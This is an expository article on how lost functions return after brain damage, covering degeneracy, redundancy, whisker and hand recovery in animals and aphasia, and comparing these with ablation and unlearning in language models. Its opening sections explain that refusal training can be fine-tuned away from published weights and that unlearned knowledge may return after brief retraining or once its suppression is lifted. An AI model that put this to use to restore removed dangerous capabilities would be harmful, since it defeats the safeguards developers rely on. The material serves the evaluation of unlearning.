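# Recovery after brain damage and the return of removed capabilities in AI models

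## What degeneracy and redundancy mean, and how a lost function can return

Recovery of function is the partial or complete return of an ability lost when disease, injury or surgery destroyed part of a nervous system. Neurologists call this damage a lesion. Clinicians see recovery most often after a stroke. A patient who cannot move a hand or finish a sentence in the first days may be able to do both some months later, although the dead tissue does not grow back. Something comparable happens in artificial neural networks. When researchers switch off part of a trained network, its performance sometimes drops less than they expected, or drops and then recovers after a little more training.

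The comparison matters for AI safety because it raises the question of what deleting part of an AI model achieves if a function can survive the loss of the part that carried it. The answer depends on what spare capacity the system had and on how the function came back. Biologists had developed much of the vocabulary to describe both well before anyone tried to remove knowledge from a language model.

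### Language models and the removal of abilities

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers (often many billions of them) that set how strongly each unit in the network influences others. An automatic procedure sets the weights during training. It compares the model's prediction with the word that actually followed and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Fine-tuning continues this procedure after the main training, on a smaller, chosen body of text.

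A model trained on much of the public internet learns information that its developers do not want it to pass on, such as knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Developers can train the model to refuse requests for this information, but the knowledge remains in the weights, and users keep finding phrasings that get around the refusal. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can fine-tune the refusal away. Removing the knowledge is attractive because a model without it cannot give it out, whatever the user asks.

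Researchers intervene on a trained model in two main ways. In an ablation, they switch off a component or replace its output, for instance with zero or with its average over many inputs, and see what changes. In unlearning, they change the model so that it behaves as if it had not learned some chosen data or ability. Unlearning may suppress knowledge, which stops it from reaching the output, or erase it from the weights, and a model may fail the same test in either case.

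### Duplicates and partial substitutes

Redundancy means that several parts do the same job at the same time when one would be enough, like two identical pumps feeding a pipe that needs only one. It is common in biology, but much biological robustness comes from parts that are not copies of each other. In *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems*, Edelman and Gally (2001) used the word degeneracy for the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function or yield the same output, and they argued that it occurs at every level from genes to populations.

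The standard example is the genetic code. Cells read genes in triplets of chemical letters, and there are 64 triplets for only 20 amino acids (Ozkirli, Herzog and Jastrzębowska, 2025, *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain–behaviour mapping*). Four of the triplets that code for the amino acid serine differ only in their last letter, so a mutation in that letter doesn't change the protein.

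Synonymous triplets are still rather close to plain duplicates. Whitacre (2010), in *Degeneracy*, emphasized that degenerate parts are interchangeable under some conditions and do different things under others. For example, cells can break down glucose by two chemical pathways, and each can replace the other if necessary, but the two do not have the same overall effect on the cell. Sajid, Parr and colleagues (2020), in *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference*, give the example of lifting a cup. A person can do this with either hand, so an injury to one hand leaves the ability intact. Using both hands at once would be redundant. Most people would not want a surgeon to operate with the weaker hand, though, so the two hands are not interchangeable for every task.

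Some biologists treat "degeneracy" and "redundancy" as synonyms. In the mathematics of neural-network parameters, "degeneracy" has an unrelated meaning, which is that the weights can change in certain directions without changing what the network computes.

Noppeney, Friston and Price (2004), in *Degenerate neuronal systems sustaining cognitive functions*, applied the biological idea of degeneracy to thinking and language and drew distinctions that matter for interpreting recovery. One brain may contain several systems that can each sustain a function. These may all be active during the task, or some may be latent, contributing little or nothing while the main system is intact. They may work by similar mechanisms or through different mental strategies. Alternatively, each person may have only one such system, but different people have different ones. Then a lesion in the same place could disable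 one patient and spare another, and a researcher comparing them might mistake the difference for recovery.

Edelman and Gally also drew a contrast with engineering, which Whitacre develops. Engineers usually give each component one function, remove side effects and add spares where they expect failures. In an evolved system nobody assigned the functions, so one part contributes to several of them and most functions draw on several parts. Whitacre adds that if part A overlaps with B, and B with C, spare capacity at A can relieve a shortage at C, because B shifts to C's work and A fills in for B. Identical spares can help only within their own group. A language model has features of both kinds of system, because engineers plan its architecture but training determines what the individual units do. There is therefore reason to expect unplanned overlaps in language models, though only experiments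 on the networks can establish that they exist.

### Putting a number on overlap

Tononi, Sporns and Edelman (1999), in *Measures of degeneracy and redundancy in biological networks*, turned both ideas into quantities. Their starting point is mutual information, the amount by which knowledge of one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The unit is the bit, which is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. To obtain the redundancy of a system, add up the information that each part carries about the output, taken singly, and subtract the information that all the parts carry together. In the notation that Albert, DasGupta and colleagues (2011) use in *A New Computationally Efficient Measure of Topological Redundancy*, slightly simplified, with X₁ to Xₙ for the parts, X for the whole system and O for the output:

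redundancy = I(X₁; O) + I(X₂; O) + … + I(Xₙ; O) − I(X; O)

If two units carry the same bit and an output copies it, each unit alone determines one bit of the output, and both together still determine only one. The redundancy is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and destroying one unit leaves the output intact. If the units instead carry unrelated bits and the output consists of both, each unit determines one bit and together they determine two. The redundancy is then 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, and destroying either unit removes half the output.

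A result well above zero on this sum doesn't show whether the units are copies or partial substitutes. Suppose that the output consists of three unrelated bits, a, b and c, and that three units carry a and b, b and c, and c and a. Each unit determines two bits and the three together determine three, so the sum is 2 + 2 + 2 − 3 = 3. No two of these units are alike, but any two of them supply the whole output, so the system survives the loss of any one. Three identical units that each carried the same two bits would score 2 + 2 + 2 − 2 = 4.

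The degeneracy measure also takes groups of parts into account. To calculate it, one divides the system into two groups in every possible way and works out how much information about the output the two groups share in each division. One then averages these amounts over divisions of the same size and sums the averages. Tononi and colleagues found that degeneracy is low if the parts all affect the output independently, or if they have similar effects but none of their own. It is high when many parts can affect the output in similar ways and can also have effects of their own.

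In the full version of both measures, the researcher injects a small amount of random noise into a part and records how much of it reaches the output. The simplified calculations above omit this step. It is needed because mutual information has no direction, so a high value could otherwise result from the output affecting the part.

Nobody can apply these formulas directly to a brain. Albert and colleagues calculate that a network of only 100 elements has more than 10³⁰ possible divisions, and they object that the redundancy figure does not identify which elements are redundant. The degeneracy figure can also mislead. Kocaoglu and Alexander (2022), in *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks*, simulated networks of ten on-off units and found that measured degeneracy rose as they cut more connections. This was probably because isolated units froze at a constant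 value, and a constant output can look the same as an undisturbed function. When the simulation occasionally flipped units at random to keep them all active, degeneracy fell as the cuts accumulated, as expected.

Sajid and colleagues define the terms differently again. They describe the brain as a system that infers the causes of what it senses. Degeneracy is the spread of its beliefs over causes that could have produced the same outcome, and redundancy is how far those beliefs have moved from its earlier ones. If either hand is equally likely to have lifted the cup, the spread is one bit. The two formalisms do not reduce simply to each other, but Sajid and colleagues conclude that what is redundant in one context may not be redundant in another, which fits Whitacre's definition well.

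### The stomach rhythm of the crab

The best-studied example of degeneracy in a nervous system is a small circuit that drives the pylorus, a part of the stomach, in crabs and lobsters. Its neurons fire repeatedly in a fixed order. *Brain's Best Kept Secret* (2023) describes a pacemaker group of one anterior burster neuron and two pyloric dilators. One lateral pyloric neuron and five to eight pyloric neurons fire after it, and the connections between the cells keep them in sequence.

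Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, reduced this circuit to three model cells, one for the pacemaker group and one for each type of follower. They simulated every combination of several versions of each cell and several strengths for each connection, more than 20 million circuits in total. About 2 per cent, or more than 400,000 circuits, produced a rhythm within the ranges measured in real animals for features such as the period and the length of each burst. Some of these working circuits had nearly indistinguishable firing patterns even though the properties of their cells and connections differed widely. According to *Brain's Best Kept Secret*, recordings from live tissue agree with the simulations, and individual animals have the same rhythm despite differences in the underlying structure.

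Later experiments tested whether circuits that behave alike in ordinary conditions also respond alike to stress. Tang, Taylor, Rinberg and Marder (2012), in *Robustness of a rhythmic circuit to short- and long-term temperature changes*, removed the ganglion containing the circuit from crabs and warmed it. Up to about 23 °C, the timing of the neurons relative to one another held steady and was similar across animals. Above that, the timing varied more from animal to animal, and at the extremes the rhythm collapsed, though it returned on cooling. The animals had differed all along, but moderate temperatures did not reveal it. Similarly, two versions of a language model can score equally on a single set of test questions yet have quite different internal arrangements, which may make them behave differently under stress.

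### Four routes of return

After a lesion or an ablation destroys a part, a function can persist or return by four main routes. The routes leave different signs and have different implications for someone who wanted to remove the function.

A duplicate may already have been at work, in which case performance does not drop and there is no loss to recover from. Price and Friston (2002), in *Degeneracy and cognitive anatomy*, noted that damage to one of several sufficient systems may leave a patient unimpaired, so a study of patients will not detect that system. However, an unimpaired patient is weak evidence for a duplicate. Ozkirli and colleagues mention people who led normal lives and learned by accident that large parts of their brain were missing, for example because of hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the skull. If the tissue went missing early or slowly, their brains may have had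 years to adjust. Language models show a related but faster effect called self-repair, in which later components offset part of an ablation within the same computation, with no change of weights. If an ablation causes no drop in performance, the developer has removed a component but left the ability in place.

A second possibility is that the damage or a later intervention activates a latent pathway by removing whatever suppressed it, often inhibition from the main route or a neighbouring region. Neuroscientists call this unmasking. It can be recognised because the function returns without practice. The function reappears as soon as the suppression ends, sometimes within minutes and sometimes nearly complete, before any learning could have built it. If a removed ability comes back in this way, it was never really absent, and anyone who finds out how to lift the suppression can restore it.

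Relearning, by contrast, needs practice. The patient exercises, or an engineer trains the network further, and connections or weights change until performance improves. The improvement is usually gradual and grows with the amount of training. Relearning may occur in spared tissue that always played some part in the function, or a region may acquire a function it never had, which neurologists call vicariation, or "take-over". The neuroscientists Tamar Makin and John Krakauer dispute that vicariation explains the classic cases.

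Relearning is also hard to interpret, because any capable learner can pick up a new skill. If a model regains an ability after a thousand training steps, we can't tell whether any of it had survived unless we know how many steps it takes to learn from scratch. Researchers therefore want a reference model, built in the same way but without the target data. They fine-tune both models on the same material and compare how quickly they learn. Suppose the reference needs 1,000 steps to reach a given score and the model after unlearning needs 50. Then much of the old ability was still in the weights. If both need about 1,000, that is good evidence of erasure, at least for this kind of retraining. In several published tests of unlearning, the knowledge has returned easily enough to suggest that it was not fully erased. Psychologists have used the same logic since the 1880s, when Hermann Ebbinghaus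 measured how much time he saved in relearning lists of syllables that he could no longer recite. Neurologists rarely have an equivalent reference, because they can't observe how the same brain would have developed without the skill.

The remaining route is compensation, in which the person reaches the same goal by a different behaviour and the original function stays lost. Someone with a paralysed right hand learns to write with the left. A reader who no longer recognises letters by sight may trace them with a finger and read by feel. A test that checks only whether the patient can do the task, such as writing a legible note, will count this as recovery. The deficit shows up again if the test records how the patient does the task or forbids the substitute behaviour. Similarly, a language model that had lost a fact might still work it out from others, so a user could get the answer even though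 the stored fact had been removed.

Real recoveries mix these routes. A stroke patient begins therapy in the same weeks that swelling goes down and stunned tissue starts working again. Daily life also provides practice, so outside an experiment it is hard to be sure that a function returned without it. The signs can suggest which route a recovery took, but they seldom prove it.

### The double-lesion test

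A second lesion can show more directly what supports a recovered function. Suppose an animal loses a skill after a lesion at site A and regains it over the following month. The experimenter then makes a lesion at site B. If the skill disappears again, site B was supporting it. If the skill survives, either another site supports it or more than one site does.

The argument needs a control animal with a lesion at B and site A intact. If that lesion alone abolishes the skill, B was necessary from the beginning, and the second lesion is not evidence about recovery. If it does little harm alone but great harm after the loss of A, the skill depends on B more than it did before. The experimenter should also check that the animal can still do unrelated tasks, since a large second lesion may make it ill. Even a clean result would not show how the skill came to depend on B, which may have held a latent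 pathway or may have changed as the animal relearned the skill during the month.

The three overlapping units described earlier show the expected pattern. Removing either the unit that carries a and b or the one that carries b and c leaves the output intact, but removing both eliminates b. The harm from losing both units therefore exceeds the sum of the separate harms, which is zero here. Sajid and colleagues call such an effect superadditive and attribute it to degeneracy. Degeneracy also explains why an older approach to brain mapping disappointed researchers. They had hoped to combine lesion studies, which identify the areas a task needs, with brain imaging, which identifies the areas that suffice for it. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* (2018) describes how they had to accept, because of degeneracy, that a function may have no single area that is both necessary and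 sufficient.

Researchers can't deliberately make the second lesion in people. Price and Friston instead proposed alternating between brain scans and lesion studies. Researchers would scan healthy volunteers and recovered patients during the task, note which regions are active, and then look for patients whose damage also includes those regions. Such patients are scarce, and stroke damage doesn't follow the boundaries an experimenter would choose. The experiment is much easier in artificial networks, where a researcher can copy a model exactly, ablate A in one copy, B in another and both in a third, and give all three the same test.

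## Touch and hand movement after damage to the cortex or its pathways

A second lesion can show which tissue a recovered skill depends on, but not what that tissue was doing before the injury. Finding that out requires recording from the same place before and after the damage. Zeiger, Marosi and colleagues (2021) did this in mice in *Barrel cortex plasticity after photothrombotic stroke involves potentiating responses of pre-existing circuits*.

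### A whisker that lost its patch of cortex

The area of cortex that processes touch from a mouse's whiskers contains clusters of cells called barrels. Each barrel receives input mainly from one whisker and shares that whisker's label, such as C1 or D3. Some cells respond to other whiskers, though. In the upper layers of the D3 barrel, about 33 per cent of the cells responded to the D3 whisker and about 14 per cent to the C1 whisker. Experience can also shift these proportions in a healthy mouse. If an experimenter plucks some of the whiskers, cells become more responsive to those that remain. Zeiger and colleagues therefore expected the neighbouring barrels to take over after the C1 barrel was destroyed, with more of their cells coming to respond to the C1 whisker.

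They destroyed the barrel with a dye that clots blood vessels when exposed to laser light. Control mice received the light without the dye. They then imaged the cortical surface in six mice with strokes and four controls. In the mice with strokes, the patch of activity for the C1 whisker disappeared and was still missing a month later. The researchers also recorded single cells in the D3 barrel of nine mice with strokes and six controls. Five days after the stroke, the share of these cells that responded to C1 had fallen below 2 per cent, and at one month it was still below its original level. After two months, they let each mouse in a separate group explore with only its C1 whisker and permanently labelled the cells that became active. Four mice with strokes had no more labelled cells around the damage than six controls had in the same region.

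A mouse with all its whiskers can manage without C1, which may be why the neighbouring cells had not changed. To test this, the researchers plucked all the other whiskers on that side of the snout in ten mice, three times a week for a month, starting a day after the stroke. Eight more mice had strokes and a sham plucking. In both groups, the share of nearby cells that responded to C1 fell, then returned to its earlier level within one to two months but did not rise above it.

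Forced use through plucking made cells that already responded to C1 respond more reliably, but it did not recruit additional cells. The researchers moved the whisker 20 times in each session. In the plucked mice, the C1-responsive cells responded to about 23 per cent of the movements before the stroke and about 31 per cent 13 days after it. In the other group, the figure stayed below its starting level until two months after the stroke. The peak size of individual responses had returned to its original level in both groups by day 13, so plucking did not make the responses lastingly larger.

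A strength of this experiment is that it followed the same animals through the injury, whereas earlier work often compared different ones. Zeiger and colleagues discuss Winship and Murphy (2008), which many researchers cite as the best evidence for take-over. That study found a small population of cells in the limb area of mouse cortex that responded more broadly one to two months after a stroke, but it used separate mice for the measurements before and after. The two experiments also studied different areas, and cells in the limb area may behave differently from those in whisker cortex. Zeiger and colleagues recorded under light anaesthesia and measured the responses of cells, not what the mice could do with the whisker. Their result is good evidence against take-over next to a small lesion in whisker cortex, but it does not rule out changes in more distant cortical areas or in the thalamus,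 which relays touch to the cortex.

### Hand maps and hand skill in monkeys

Experiments on movement can track both a skill and the map of the brain tissue that controls it. The primary motor cortex (M1) sends commands towards the muscles. Researchers map it by passing a tiny current through a fine electrode at many points and noting which part of the body moves each time.

Nudo and colleagues (1996) trained squirrel monkeys to pick up food with their fingers, mapped the primary motor cortex (M1), and then caused a small stroke in part of its hand area. Makin and Krakauer (2023) report in *Against cortical reorganisation* that three monkeys resumed intensive training five days after the stroke and regained their former dexterity in about three to four weeks. They also report that when the cortex was mapped again, stimulation at some neighbouring points that had previously moved the elbow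 or shoulder now moved the fingers or wrist. Many neuroscientists took these results as proof that training makes undamaged cortex take over the lost function.

Results from monkeys that received no training undermine that conclusion. According to *Cortical Plasticity during Motor Learning and Recovery after Ischemic Stroke* (2011), the finger representation shrank by more than half within a month of strokes that destroyed about 30 per cent of the finger area. It was still 25 per cent smaller after four months, while the elbow and shoulder areas had grown. Yet these monkeys regained their dexterity in about two months. In a later experiment, training did not begin until a month after the stroke, and the finger area still shrank. Makin and Krakauer point out that performance recovered to a similar level in all three experiments, although the maps had changed in quite different ways.

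So recovery does not require a larger finger map. A larger map might still have helped, since the monkeys that trained early recovered sooner, but training could have caused the faster recovery and the larger map independently. An older finding fits this explanation. In the mid-twentieth century, Glees and Cole destroyed the thumb area in monkeys and found that it reappeared in the adjacent cortex. *Recovery after brain injury* (2013) suggests that these monkeys may have needed the hand in daily life after the injury, which would have served as training.

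*Identifying the role of the reticulospinal tract for strength and motor recovery* (2023) summarises work in which researchers destroyed the elbow area of M1 in macaques and then gave them intensive rehabilitation. Gross reaching returned within a few weeks and by week 16 was nearly as fast as before the damage, although the elbow area was still completely absent from the motor map. A region of the brainstem now had a larger representation of the affected arm. Someone who examined only M1 would have wrongly concluded that the monkeys could no longer reach.

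Liu and Rouiller (1999) applied the double-lesion test to two monkeys. They destroyed the entire hand area of M1, and the monkeys had recovered significantly by about four months. At nine months, they injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, into what was left of M1, and the recovered skill survived. Disabling the premotor cortex, which lies in front of M1 and helps to plan movements, brought the deficit back. Makin and Krakauer regard this as some of the strongest evidence against take-over by the rest of M1, and they note that premotor cortex also has a hand representation in uninjured animals. The sample is very small, and the result does not show how much the skill depended on premotor cortex before the injury. But the experiment does locate the recovered skill outside the rest of M1, which many researchers would have examined first.

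If spared tissue relearned the skill from nothing, recovery might follow the course of the original learning. *Is there a correlation between functional recovery of manual dexterity* (2026) compares learning and recovery in monkeys that retrieved food pellets from slots in a board. Monkeys that had learned the task quickly did not recover faster after an M1 lesion. If anything, the slow learners recovered more steeply and reached higher scores. This suggests that learning and recovery rely on different mechanisms, although a correlation in a few animals can't identify them.

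### Ways round a cut in the spinal cord

Cortical commands reach the hand through the corticospinal tract, a bundle of fibres running from the cortex into the spinal cord. Some of these fibres connect directly to motoneurons, the cells that make muscles contract. Isa, Kinoshita and Nishimura (2013), in *Role of Direct vs. Indirect Pathways from the Motor Cortex*, explain that this direct connection evolved alongside hand dexterity, and that damage to the fibres impairs separate finger movements in higher primates. Most researchers therefore believed that skilled hand use depended on the direct connection. However, primates also retain older, indirect pathways that pass through other neurons before reaching the motoneurons. One runs through propriospinal neurons, which link different levels of the spinal cord. The ones in this pathway lie in the neck, at segments C3 and C4.

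If surgeons sever the corticospinal tract on one side between segments C4 and C5, commands from M1 can no longer reach the hand motoneurons directly, but they can still reach them through propriospinal neurons above the cut. *Origin of Multisynaptic Corticospinal Pathway to Forelimb Segments in Macaques* describes two monkeys that had performed a precision-grip task almost perfectly before such a lesion. Their success rate immediately fell to zero, then climbed to as much as 95 per cent within three weeks. At that point they could not yet move their fingers independently, and their success rates remained significantly lower than before the injury.

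Their grip can also remain unusual. *Evolution, biomechanics, and neurobiology converge to explain selective finger motor control* (2024) reports that monkeys with this kind of lesion less often managed a true pinch between the tips of the thumb and index finger. They also tensed opposing finger and wrist muscles together more than normal, and motor areas on both sides of the brain were unusually active. An animal can therefore reach a 95 per cent success rate while performing the task in a considerably different way than before the lesion.

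Isa's group tested the indirect route by blocking it (Tohyama and colleagues, 2017, *Contribution of propriospinal neurons to recovery of hand dexterity after corticospinal tract lesions in monkeys*). They used two viruses that together made only the chosen neurons produce a toxin, and only while the animal received a particular drug. The toxin stops a neuron from passing signals on, and the effect wears off after the drug is withdrawn. In four monkeys that had already recovered fully or partly from the cut, the block partly impaired precision grip. Two others had the route blocked during the injury and for months afterward, and they did not regain the grip.

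The timing of the block therefore made a large difference. The indirect route seems to have been necessary for recovery to begin, but other pathways could later take over much of its role. The size of the effect is uncertain because the group that failed to recover had only two animals. The same researchers had previously found that blocking these neurons also disturbs reaching and grasping in uninjured monkeys. The route was thus already partly active before the injury, and it became more important once the direct connection was gone.

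Some of the later support involves new nerve growth. *Reorganization of Corticospinal Projections after Prominent Recovery of Finger Dexterity* (2023) reports that in macaques, 5 to 29 months after a similar lesion, corticospinal fibres from both sides of the brain had sprouted new branches above and below the cut, some of them towards hand motoneurons. Inputs from the brainstem can also strengthen. According to *Involvement of the reticulospinal tract in the pathogenesis of spasticity after stroke* (2026), in macaques that had recovered from corticospinal lesions, the total input from one brainstem pathway to the motoneurons of the small hand muscles was 2.5 times that in control animals. Input to the motoneurons of the forearm extensors, which help to open the hand, did not change consistently, so recovery by this route can favour some muscles over others.

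### How much hand and arm function returns in people

Most strokes occur in the territory of the middle cerebral artery, which supplies much of the motor cortex. *Arm Control and its Recovery after Selective Lesions of Sensorimotor Cortex* (2026) reports that hemiparesis, or weakness on one side of the body, affects more than 80 per cent of patients soon after a stroke and 40 per cent in the long term. *Constraint-Induced Movement Therapy Promotes Contralesional Red Nucleus Plasticity* (2025) reports that it affects more than half of survivors at six months and that motor recovery levels off after three to six months. The two estimates need not conflict, because the proportion depends on which patients researchers include and when they examine them.

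The arm tends to recover in a regular order. It is weak at first, then reflexes become exaggerated, and movement returns in fixed combinations called synergies. For instance, when a patient lifts the arm at the shoulder, the elbow, wrist and fingers may bend as well. Many patients later regain the ability to move one joint at a time, but recovery can stop at any stage.

The number of surviving corticospinal fibres is one of the more useful predictors of how much a patient will recover, because the cortex can adapt only to the extent that its commands can still reach the spinal cord. Clinicians can test the pathway by delivering a magnetic pulse over M1 and checking for a response in the muscles of the affected arm. A response in the first days shows that at least some of the pathway works, and patients who have one generally do better. *Spatiotemporal Remodeling of Neural Excitability Following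 Ischemic Stroke* (2026) likewise connects improvement in the arm with the return of responsiveness in M1 and the corticospinal tract on the damaged side. The test measures the pathway's function rather than the number of surviving fibres, so a missing early response may come from temporarily stunned tissue.

### The proportional recovery rule

A well-known claim goes further and says how much each patient will recover. Prabhakaran and colleagues (2008), in *Inter-individual variability in the capacity for motor recovery after ischemic stroke*, used the Fugl-Meyer scale, which scores arm movement from 0 to 66. They found that most patients regained about 70 per cent of the points they had lost. With X for the first score and Y for the score some months later, the rule is:

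Y − X ≈ 0.7 × (66 − X)

A patient who starts at 16 has lost 50 points and should regain about 35, ending at 51. One who starts at 46 should regain 14 and end at 60. Some severely affected patients recovered far less, and the researchers treated them as exceptions. Byblow and colleagues (2015), in *Proportional recovery after stroke depends on corticomotor integrity*, found that the rule held only for patients whose muscles still responded to magnetic stimulation. If the rule were correct, it would suggest that the same biological process governs recovery in everyone with a working corticospinal tract, and that ordinary therapy has little effect on how much they recover.

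The evidence for the rule consisted mainly of very high correlations between the points lost and the points regained. Hope and colleagues (2019), in *Recovery after stroke: not so proportional after all?*, showed that such correlations can arise without any real relationship. The first score, X, appears on both sides of the comparison, so the two quantities are bound to move together. Suppose that final scores have nothing at all to do with first scores. The correlation between 66 − X and Y − X is then:

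r = σ(X) / √(σ(X)² + σ(Y)²)

where σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. If first and final scores spread equally widely, r is already 0.71. If the final scores spread half as widely, it is 0.89. Final scores usually do bunch together, because many patients approach the maximum of 66 and the scale cannot register any further improvement. A high correlation would therefore appear even if the first score told a doctor nothing about the final one.

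Excluding patients who did not fit the rule made the problem worse. When researchers identify exceptions by their poor recovery, the remaining patients will look more alike. A doctor who meets a new patient can't use the eventual outcome to decide whether the rule applies. A muscle response in the first days avoids this difficulty because it is available before the outcome is known.

This criticism leaves the 70 per cent rule unproven but does not show that recovery is random. A fairer test would predict the final score itself in patients whose data were not used to fit the rule, and compare the prediction with simpler ones. The evidence for the value of the muscle response is stronger because researchers can compare patients with and without one on their final scores alone, without any subtraction.

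### Telling recovery from compensation

A higher score can also reflect compensation. Someone with a weak arm may lean from the waist to reach a cup, or trap a coin against the palm because the fingers can't pinch. The Fugl-Meyer scale partly avoids this problem by testing particular movements, including some outside the usual synergies.

Researchers get closer to the answer by recording the movement itself. *How deep is your recovery?* (2026) illustrates this with simulated reaches by a hypothetical patient. Two weeks after the stroke, the hand makes several corrective turns on the way to the target, and repeated attempts end in different places. At eight weeks the path is smoother and the attempts are more alike, so control has improved, not just the number of successful reaches. But the trunk could still be doing some of the work when the hand's path is smooth, so researchers also need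 to record the joints and muscles. Ideally, they would compare these recordings with ones made before the stroke, but those rarely exist.

In *Comparison of Functional Recovery of Manual Dexterity after Unilateral Spinal Cord Lesion*, Hoogewoud, Hamadjida and colleagues (2013) compared how macaques with spinal cord lesions and macaques with motor cortex lesions picked pellets out of vertical and horizontal slots. They asked whether the animals returned to their original movement patterns or adopted new strategies that depended on the type of lesion.

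Treatment makes the distinction harder to draw. Constraint-induced movement therapy restrains the good hand so that the patient has to use the weak one, much as plucking made the mice depend on a single whisker. It can help patients who have stopped using a limb that still has some ability. They may improve because they have stronger control of the arm, are more willing to use it, or have practiced a substitute movement. A patient may benefit from all of these, but only stronger control counts as the return of a lost function.

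### Does the cortex acquire new computations?

Makin and Krakauer use the experiments on whiskers and hands in a wider argument. They accept that the injured brain changes and that patients recover, but they deny that areas of cortex take on new kinds of work. They count a change as reorganisation only if it meets three criteria. The area must receive a new input or, in motor cortex, produce a new output. It must perform a computation that it does not perform in a normal brain. Both changes must also matter for behaviour, which requires the rest of the brain to use the results.

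They propose instead that injury and training strengthen capacities that were already there. Their first example is the mouse cells that responded more reliably to C1. Practice can increase the effect of a weak input, and so can the loss of a dominant one. They apply the same account to finger maps that change immediately after a surgeon cuts a nerve, and to language in people who lose left-hemisphere tissue early in life. On this view, how much function can return depends mainly on which related abilities the surviving tissue had before the damage.

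Makin and Krakauer also attribute apparent take-overs to how researchers draw maps. A typical map of the touch area assigns each point to the finger that activates it most, even if other fingers activate it nearly as much. If a researcher numbs the index finger and redraws the map with the remaining four, the index finger's points are reassigned to its neighbours, as if those fingers had taken them over. In one brain-imaging study, researchers obtained statistically the same map by leaving the index finger out of measurements made before any numbing, so the apparent take-over came from excluding one finger from the comparison.

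The most difficult case for Makin and Krakauer's position comes from ferrets. Experimenters rerouted nerve fibres from the eyes of newborn animals into the hearing pathway, and the auditory cortex developed patches of cells that preferred lines at particular angles, much as visual cortex does. The adult animals could respond to a light through this pathway, and they lost the ability when researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex. Makin and Krakauer accept that the auditory cortex received new input and that its cells responded in new ways. They argue that detecting a light needs only a general computation that many sensory areas share, and that the task gave no evidence that the ferrets used the preference for angles. They are right about the task, but it did not rule out that the ferrets could use this preference. The surgery also created a connection that would not have formed by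 itself, so the result is weak evidence about what happens after an ordinary injury.

Experiments on deaf cats provide firmer support. In three cats deafened soon after birth, cooling an auditory area that normally helps to locate sounds almost abolished their ability to locate a visual target on the opposite side. The same cooling did not affect vision in hearing cats. When the researchers deactivated a visual area instead, both deaf and hearing cats failed the visual task. The deaf cats' auditory area had become important for locating things by sight, a job close to its usual one, but it could not take over from the visual area on which it depended.

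Critics have replied most directly in the case of blindness. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness*, accept the three criteria as a reasonable test of reorganisation in the strict sense, but doubt that stronger existing inputs can explain everything. In people blind from birth, parts of visual cortex respond to spoken language and mental arithmetic, and the responses vary with the grammatical complexity of a sentence or the difficulty of a sum. Greater activity is associated with better performance on grammatical tasks. Locating a sound resembles locating an object by sight, but language and arithmetic don't resemble seeing in that way.

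This is the best of the replies because it concerns what the tissue responds to, not just how active it is. But activity can accompany a task without contributing to it, so the evidence does not meet the requirement that the change matter for behaviour. Brief magnetic stimulation over the back of the head does cause blind people to make more errors when reading Braille, but Makin and Krakauer object that its effects spread to connected regions. Xiao and colleagues keep the word "reorganization" as a description and do not claim that anyone has conclusively shown an entirely new computation, so they disagree with Makin and Krakauer less than the vocabulary suggests.

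Makin's group scanned three people before and after an arm amputation and found that the cortical maps of the hand and lips stayed stable. Juan de los Reyes Aguilar, a neurophysiologist at a Spanish hospital for spinal injuries, praised the design but questioned how far the result extends. Amputation leaves the sensory neurons alive, and the surgeons had connected the cut nerves to other muscles, so signals could still reach the hand area. A spinal cord injury can stop those signals entirely, so he thinks map changes are more likely after one. He also noted that two of the three people had pain that persisted or worsened and changed in quality, which a stable map of touch does not explain.

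The sprouting in monkeys is hard to explain by strengthening existing connections alone, because it produced new branches towards hand motoneurons. It still seems compatible with the claim that cortex acquires no new computation, since the motor cortex may use these branches for the hand control it had always provided. Zeiger and colleagues observe that neuroscientists use "remapping" for changes at the scale of synapses, cells, circuits and the whole brain. A recovering animal may show change at one of these scales and none at another, as the macaques did when they reached normally with no elbow area left in M1.

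## Language after damage to the left hemisphere

Researchers answered some of the questions about whiskers and hands by recording from the same animal before and after an injury. They cannot do this for language, which other animals lack, and they rarely have a scan of a patient's language areas from before the stroke. Most of the evidence therefore comes from people they first studied after the damage.

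Aphasia is a loss of language that follows brain damage, most often a stroke in the left hemisphere. It can affect speaking, understanding, reading and writing, and people with global aphasia lose nearly all of these abilities. The areas most important for language lie around the deep fold above the temporal lobe. They include the left inferior frontal cortex, which contains Broca's area, and the left posterior temporal cortex, which contains Wernicke's area. Each has a counterpart in the same position in the right hemisphere.

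### The usual course of recovery

Levy, Entrup and colleagues (2024), in *Multivariate lesion symptom mapping for predicting trajectories of recovery from aphasia*, studied 217 people who had aphasia in the first days after a stroke, and retested as many as they could over the following year. They used the Quick Aphasia Battery, on which 10 means no impairment and a score below about 8.9 indicates aphasia. The average first score was 5.8. Eighteen patients were initially too impaired to take the test. A month later these eighteen averaged 4.9, with scores ranging from 0 to about 8.

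*Independent contributions of language activations in left and right temporal cortex* (Schneck, Levy and colleagues, 2026) reports later scores for 48 patients from the same research programme. The 38 who could take the test at the start improved from an average of 6.2 to 8.2 by their latest scan, roughly three months or more after the stroke. The ten who couldn't take it at first reached an average of 4.4.

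Most of the improvement in language comes early. Brady (2021), in *Predictors of Poststroke Aphasia Recovery*, pooled individual patients' records from many earlier studies and found that gains continued beyond six months but were smaller. *Subtle language deficits in WAB-recovered patients at 12 months after left-hemisphere stroke* (2026) reports that some patients whom a standard test classes as recovered still have subtle deficits a year after the stroke.

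### Two kinds of spare capacity

Stefaniak, Halai and Lambon Ralph (2020) discuss two principles that could explain why language returns. *A unified neurocomputational bilateral model of spoken language production in healthy participants* (Chang and Lambon Ralph, 2020) describes both and tests them in a simulation.

One mechanism of recovery is degeneracy. After damage to the usual network, a patient may rely on another pathway, a previously quiet region, or regions outside the language system. Sajid, Holmes and colleagues (2021), in *Simulating lesion-dependent functional recovery mechanisms*, give the example of reading aloud. Someone who can no longer recognise whole words may sound them out from their spelling instead. This works for "lamp" but not for "yacht", so it is only a partial substitute.

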